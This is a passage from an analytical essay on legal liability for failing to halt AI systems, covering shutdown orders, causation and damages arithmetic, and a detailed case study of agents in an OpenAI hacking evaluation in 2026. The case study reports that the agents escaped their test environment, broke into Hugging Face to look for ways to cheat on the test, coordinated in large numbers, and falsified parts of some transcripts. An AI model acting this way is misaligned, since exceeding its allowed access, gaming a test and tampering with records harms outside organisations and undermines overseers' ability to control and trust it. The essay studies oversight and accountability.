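Attackers might also use a shutdown control. The malware in the Saudi petrochemical plant targeted the plant's safety system, and a hostile state would gain a great deal by switching off a model on which another country's hospitals rely. The danger would be greatest if officials could shut the model down directly. Under the Kill Switch Act they would send an order to the company, whose employees would carry it out, so an attacker would have to deceive those employees or break into the company's systems. The company can verify the order by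 calling a known number. It can already switch off its own servers, so the additional risk comes mainly from making a full shutdown quicker. Requiring two employees to approve a full shutdown would delay it by a few minutes, which is usually acceptable when thousands of organisations depend on the model.

A halt order could expire on a fixed date unless the authority persuades a judge that the company has not met published conditions for restarting. Critics of open-ended halts want expiry dates, and the Clean Air Act's 60-day limit is a precedent, but a dangerous model should not return merely because a deadline has passed. Restart conditions, like those for the 737 Max, avoid that problem, but a government could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never agreeing that the company has met them. Combining the two would require the authority to keep justifying the halt and would let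 the company know what it had to fix.

### An order for the pharmacies

The health regulator could apply all this in a one-page order. It would require every pharmacy with the update to stop the agent from processing methotrexate prescriptions tonight. Pharmacists would have to handle those prescriptions by hand and ring patients who may already have the wrong dose. The agent could continue with other medicines unless someone found similar errors there. The company could challenge the order within 48 hours, and an official who did not issue it would have to decide the challenge within five days. The order would expire after 30 days unless a judge extended it.

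The condition for restarting needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the regulator requires the corrected agent to process 1,000 realistic test prescriptions for methotrexate without an error. When a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*, here 0.3 percent. At that rate, a chain that fills 2,000 such prescriptions a month could still give six patients a month the wrong dose. With 30,000 faultless tests, the limit falls to 0.01 percent, or about one wrong dose every five months. Software can run that many tests overnight, but the limit is valid only if the tests resemble the prescriptions that doctors write. Even then, the regulator might let the agent return only if a pharmacist confirms each dose of methotrexate.

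## Judging who is liable for a failure to halt

Suppose the health regulator's order comes too late, and the family of a patient who took methotrexate every day goes to court. Unlike the regulator, which only had to decide whether to stop the agent, the court must decide whether somebody should have stopped it sooner and how much of the harm that person must pay for.

### Six questions in order

A judge, or an investigator inside a company, can ask the same questions about each person involved:

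1. Did this person have a duty to halt the process?
2. Had the trigger occurred, and when?
3. What did this person know at that moment, and what should they have known?
4. Could they have halted the process?
5. Would a halt have averted the harm?
6. Who else failed?

A "no" to any of the first five questions usually ends the claim against that person, so asking them in order saves work. For example, if a bystander had no duty, nobody needs to find out what he saw. The answer to the sixth question rarely excuses anyone, but it affects how much each person pays.

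A written trigger sets the minute when the supervisor should have acted. Without one, the court must decide when a reasonable supervisor would have stopped the process, and people judge this badly once they know what happened next. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked one group whether a city should take more precautions against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify them. Most of a second group, who knew that the flood had happened, called the decision not to take them negligent.

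The knowledge required for liability depends on the kind of case. For negligence, it is enough that the supervisor should have known about the problem. Many crimes require actual knowledge, so a supervisor who never looked at her screen may owe compensation but escape conviction. Knowledge is harder to establish for a company, because one employee may know about odd payments and another about a faulty update. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. Other courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way, particularly where a crime requires intent.

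### What the delay cost

On New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen in London drank tea, began vomiting and went to a hospital. The doctor on duty told them, without seeing them, to go home and call their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died a few hours later of arsenic poisoning. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital*, the judge found the hospital careless but dismissed the widow's claim, because the poison would have killed her husband even if the doctor had treated him.

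A failure to halt likewise causes only the harm that a halt would have averted. Suppose a brokerage's agent starts selling its customers' shares at absurdly low prices. The customers lose $1 million a minute for 45 minutes. An alarm sounds at minute 5, and a competent response takes 10 minutes, so a careful supervisor would have stopped the agent at minute 15. The loss due to the failure to halt is

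(45 − 5 − 10) × $1 million = $30 million.

The other $15 million would have been lost anyway. The customers may still recover it from the brokerage, but only on another ground, such as carelessness in letting the agent trade without an automatic limit.

The 10 minutes is an estimate that each side will dispute. If competent supervisors take from 8 to 15 minutes, the figure lies between $25 million and $32 million. The supervisor's own drill times would be good evidence, which is another reason to record them.

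It may also be unclear whether the stop control would have worked. In an ordinary civil case, the customers must show that it probably would have. If its chance of working was 60 percent, they receive the full $30 million, and if it was 40 percent, they receive nothing. Some American courts award a proportion of the damages to patients who lose a chance of recovery, but the House of Lords refused to do so in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Under the all-or-nothing rule, a firm could escape liability for never using its stop control because the control was unreliable. The better claim against that firm is that it should not have run the agent with such a control.

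In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a halt would have averted the harm, so a 60 percent probability would not be nearly enough.

### When several people could have stopped it

Suppose the firm that supplied the brokerage's agent could also disable it. At minute 20, another client told the supplier about the same fault. The supplier needed 10 minutes too, so it should have stopped the agent at minute 30.

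| Minutes | Customers' loss | Whose delay caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | $15 million | Nobody's |
| 15 to 30 | $15 million | The brokerage's |
| 30 to 45 | $15 million | The brokerage's and the supplier's |

Neither firm can defend its inaction during the last 15 minutes by saying that the other could have stopped the agent. Each could have stopped it alone, so each firm's inaction was a cause. If stopping the agent had required both firms to act, each could have argued that acting alone would have achieved nothing. The German judges rejected that excuse in the leather spray case.

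Courts commonly divide a shared loss according to how badly each party behaved. If a court thought the brokerage was twice as much to blame as the supplier, because the brokerage had the alarm on its screen, the brokerage would bear $10 million of the shared loss and the supplier $5 million. The brokerage's total would then be $25 million.

Under joint and several liability, the customers may not have to wait for that calculation. They can collect the whole shared $15 million from either firm, which must then recover from the other whatever it paid beyond its own share. If the brokerage goes bankrupt, the supplier bears the full $15 million. Many American states have limited this rule because it can place a heavy burden on a defendant who was only slightly at fault. California keeps it for financial losses but not for pain and suffering.

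### Proof when one party has the logs

The injured person must normally prove each of the first five points, but the brokerage has the alerts, the trading records and the messages between its staff. Courts have long dealt with this problem. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to have it valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and would not return them. Since the goldsmith did not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality.

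American courts can order a company to hand over its records before trial. If the company has failed to preserve electronic evidence, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Careless deletion has milder consequences. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further in the cases it covers. A claimant with a plausible case can ask for the relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

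These rules leave a gap for failures to halt, because a presumption that the product was defective does not establish when a supervisor noticed the defect. To prove that, the claimant needs the alerts and the staff's messages.

### Who noticed OpenAI's escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

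OpenAI's August technical report shows that its staff had several chances to act. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had used it mainly on internal coding work. Most of the alerts about these agents came from ordinary security tools.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | No halt recorded |
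| 27 June | An evaluation probing OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Nothing recorded about the intrusion at Hugging Face | No halt |
| 19 July | Unusual activity, in an alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
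| 20 July | Stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised | Blocked the evaluation from running at all |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably the intruders.

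Part of the intrusion also ended without anyone intending to halt it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research. They found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended, including those of all the agents they had identified as central coordinators.

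OpenAI took longer to stop everything. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version.

### Applying the questions to OpenAI

No court has answered the six questions for this incident. The answers here come from applying the general tests to the published facts, and a court with fuller evidence could disagree.

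OpenAI probably had a duty to halt its agents. It trained the models, chose the test and ran the environment, so as developer, deployer and host it could not blame another firm in the chain. Its position resembles that of the officers on Brownsea Island, whose charges predictably tried to escape. The main difficulty is that the agents took data and credentials and caused others expense but injured nobody, and a claim for this purely financial loss may need a basis in statute.

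The trigger had arguably occurred by 27 June. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the incident would probably have required a pause, because the responders had traced that day's alert to real activity by the agents. But California's Evidence Code bars a claimant from using precautions taken after an event to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise be afraid to take them. So a claimant would have to show that a careful laboratory would have stopped the run under the standards that applied in June.

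OpenAI's knowledge is harder to establish. Its on-call staff knew in June that agents were misusing an internal service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Together, these facts support a finding that the company should have known the test was unsafe, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI knew between 11 and 13 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

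OpenAI could have halted the test, since it took the compromised service offline on 5 July and stopped the runs two weeks later. It is less clear who had the authority to order a halt. The on-call staff "advised" against stopping, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who makes such decisions.

Whether a halt would have averted the harm depends on its date. A halt on 27 June might only have postponed the harm, because when OpenAI interrupted the agents' access in early July, repaired the flaw it had found and restarted, the agents reached the internet by another route within about a day. The restart on 7 July is a stronger ground for criticism. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations closed until it understood what the agents had been doing, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have begun on 8 July.

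A halt during those runs could also have prevented the breach. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before it, which is ample time under a 30-minute rule. But OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the June alert shows that staff can receive a warning and still let the run continue.

The five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops on 19 July did not harm Hugging Face, because the intrusion had ended six days earlier. But during that time, the agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems.

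OpenAI could argue that others also failed, pointing to previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software, Hugging Face's weaknesses, and users who had left their passwords exposed online. A court might reduce damages for some of these failures, but they do little to explain why OpenAI restarted the test.

### What outsiders can prove

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for a total of six days and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors and graders see.

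The larger gap in the evidence is why the staff let the run continue in June. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the company's own investigation was outside their remit. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of the staff's reasons. A court would need the staff's messages and testimony.

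### The lawsuits

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction to prevent further intrusions. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which requires a knowing act, and on the state's ban on arguing in defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

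The ban stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove knowledge, which is probably the weakest part of its case. LASST must also show that it has the right to sue, since the agents did not break into its systems. It argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources.

LASST mostly complains about things OpenAI did, such as switching off safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. This is a shrewd approach because a claimant who can point to an act need not prove a duty to halt. OpenAI's later experiments give the complaint some support. When OpenAI gave its agents the program and standing instructions from its commercial products, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI can answer that a test of models' capabilities has to leave out some safeguards.

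California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His complaint comes closer to alleging a failure to halt, because it accuses the company of ignoring obvious signs that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports further allegations that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and notified the organisations affected, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

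Bonta wants an injunction, repayment of losses and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 for each defendant. A court could count violations differently, but an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the money.

### Halting without good cause

A person can also be liable for stopping a process that was working properly. A host that suspends a shop's agent on the busiest weekend of the year may have broken its contract, and the shop can claim its lost profit. Perez observes that discussions of kill switches don't settle who is responsible when someone activates a stop wrongly, or when a stop fails or comes too late.

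Suppose a host sees a customer's program behaving strangely and thinks there is a 10 percent chance it is attacking outsiders, who would lose $5 million. Stopping the program until morning would cost the customer $100,000. A halt would save outsiders an expected $500,000, five times the customer's loss, so the host should stop the program. But if the host must pay for needless halts and owes nothing for failing to halt, it would expect to lose $90,000 (90 percent of $100,000) by halting and nothing by waiting.

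A law protecting halts made in good faith would remove the $90,000. But it would give the host no reason to halt the program, so a legislator who wants it stopped has to add a duty to halt. Combining that duty with complete immunity would produce too many halts. At a 1 percent chance of an attack, a halt saves outsiders only $50,000 and costs the customer $100,000, but the host would still order it because the customer bears the cost.

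Legal protection for halting an AI process should require an honest belief, based on reasonable grounds, that the process was dangerous, and a halt no wider than the suspected danger. Banking law offers a precedent. In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank* (2012), a customer claimed more than $300 million after the bank delayed four transfers because it suspected money laundering. The judge dismissed the claim because the bank's staff had genuinely suspected it. In the United States, software firms have a similar protection when they block harmful material in good faith. In 2019, a federal appeals court refused to let Malwarebytes, a security company, use that protection against an allegation that it had blocked a competitor's programs to damage the competitor's business. A host that also sells AI agents would be similarly tempted to halt its competitors' agents.

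Protecting a host that stops a program in good faith leaves an innocent customer with a $100,000 loss. Insurance could cover the loss, or the host could pay if it kept the program stopped after the suspicion had cleared.

### The supervisor or the company

The case for holding individuals liable is that companies can treat penalties as a cost of business, but few people will risk prison or their career to keep an agent running. Individual liability also gives managers a reason to listen to bad news. In June, Florida's attorney general named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in a separate suit over alleged harm to consumers. The responsible corporate officer doctrine from *Park* is harsher, but it does not cover AI in general.

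The case against personal liability is strongest for junior staff. No known rule required the engineer who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June to halt it, and the engineer may have lacked the authority to do so. Punishing such a person would teach others to halt processes too readily or to keep their doubts out of writing. In California, the employer would often end up paying the damages anyway, because employers there must reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

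British bank regulation can hold both a company and an individual executive liable. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the outsourcing behind the move. Abarca held a named senior post with defined responsibilities, so regulators did not have to work out after the failure who was responsible. The same approach would suit an AI company, where the executive who controls testing would answer for a failure to provide triggers and stop controls.

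### Fault or strict liability

Under a fault rule, the brokerage in the earlier example pays for its $30 million delay, and its customers bear the first $15 million unless they can prove some other carelessness. Under strict liability, it pays all $45 million. Under either rule, each further minute of delay costs it $1 million. Strict liability also rewards improvements that a court might never have required. If the brokerage could have moved the alarm from minute 5 to minute 1, it would have saved $4 million under strict liability, but under a fault rule that saving might have gone entirely to its customers.

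Strict liability also spares injured people from having to work out what happened during a night shift from someone else's logs. It may even make companies more candid. OpenAI has reason to say little about the June decision while its fault is in dispute, but if it had to pay regardless of fault, explaining the decision would not increase the amount it owed.

Defenders of the fault rule reply that a firm which took every reasonable precaution has done nothing wrong, and that unlimited liability could end useful work, including tests that make models safer. Strict liability would also be a poor rule for hosts, because they might have to turn many customers away. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards off somewhat resembles blasting, but the rule covers only physical harm, and only from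 activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. OpenAI could argue that a properly isolated test is safe.

Strict liability and fault liability can apply to different defendants. A company that runs hazardous agents is the better candidate for strict liability to outsiders, since it chooses whether to run them and can insure against the loss. An individual supervisor should be liable only for fault, which requires that she knew or should have known of the danger and had a working control.
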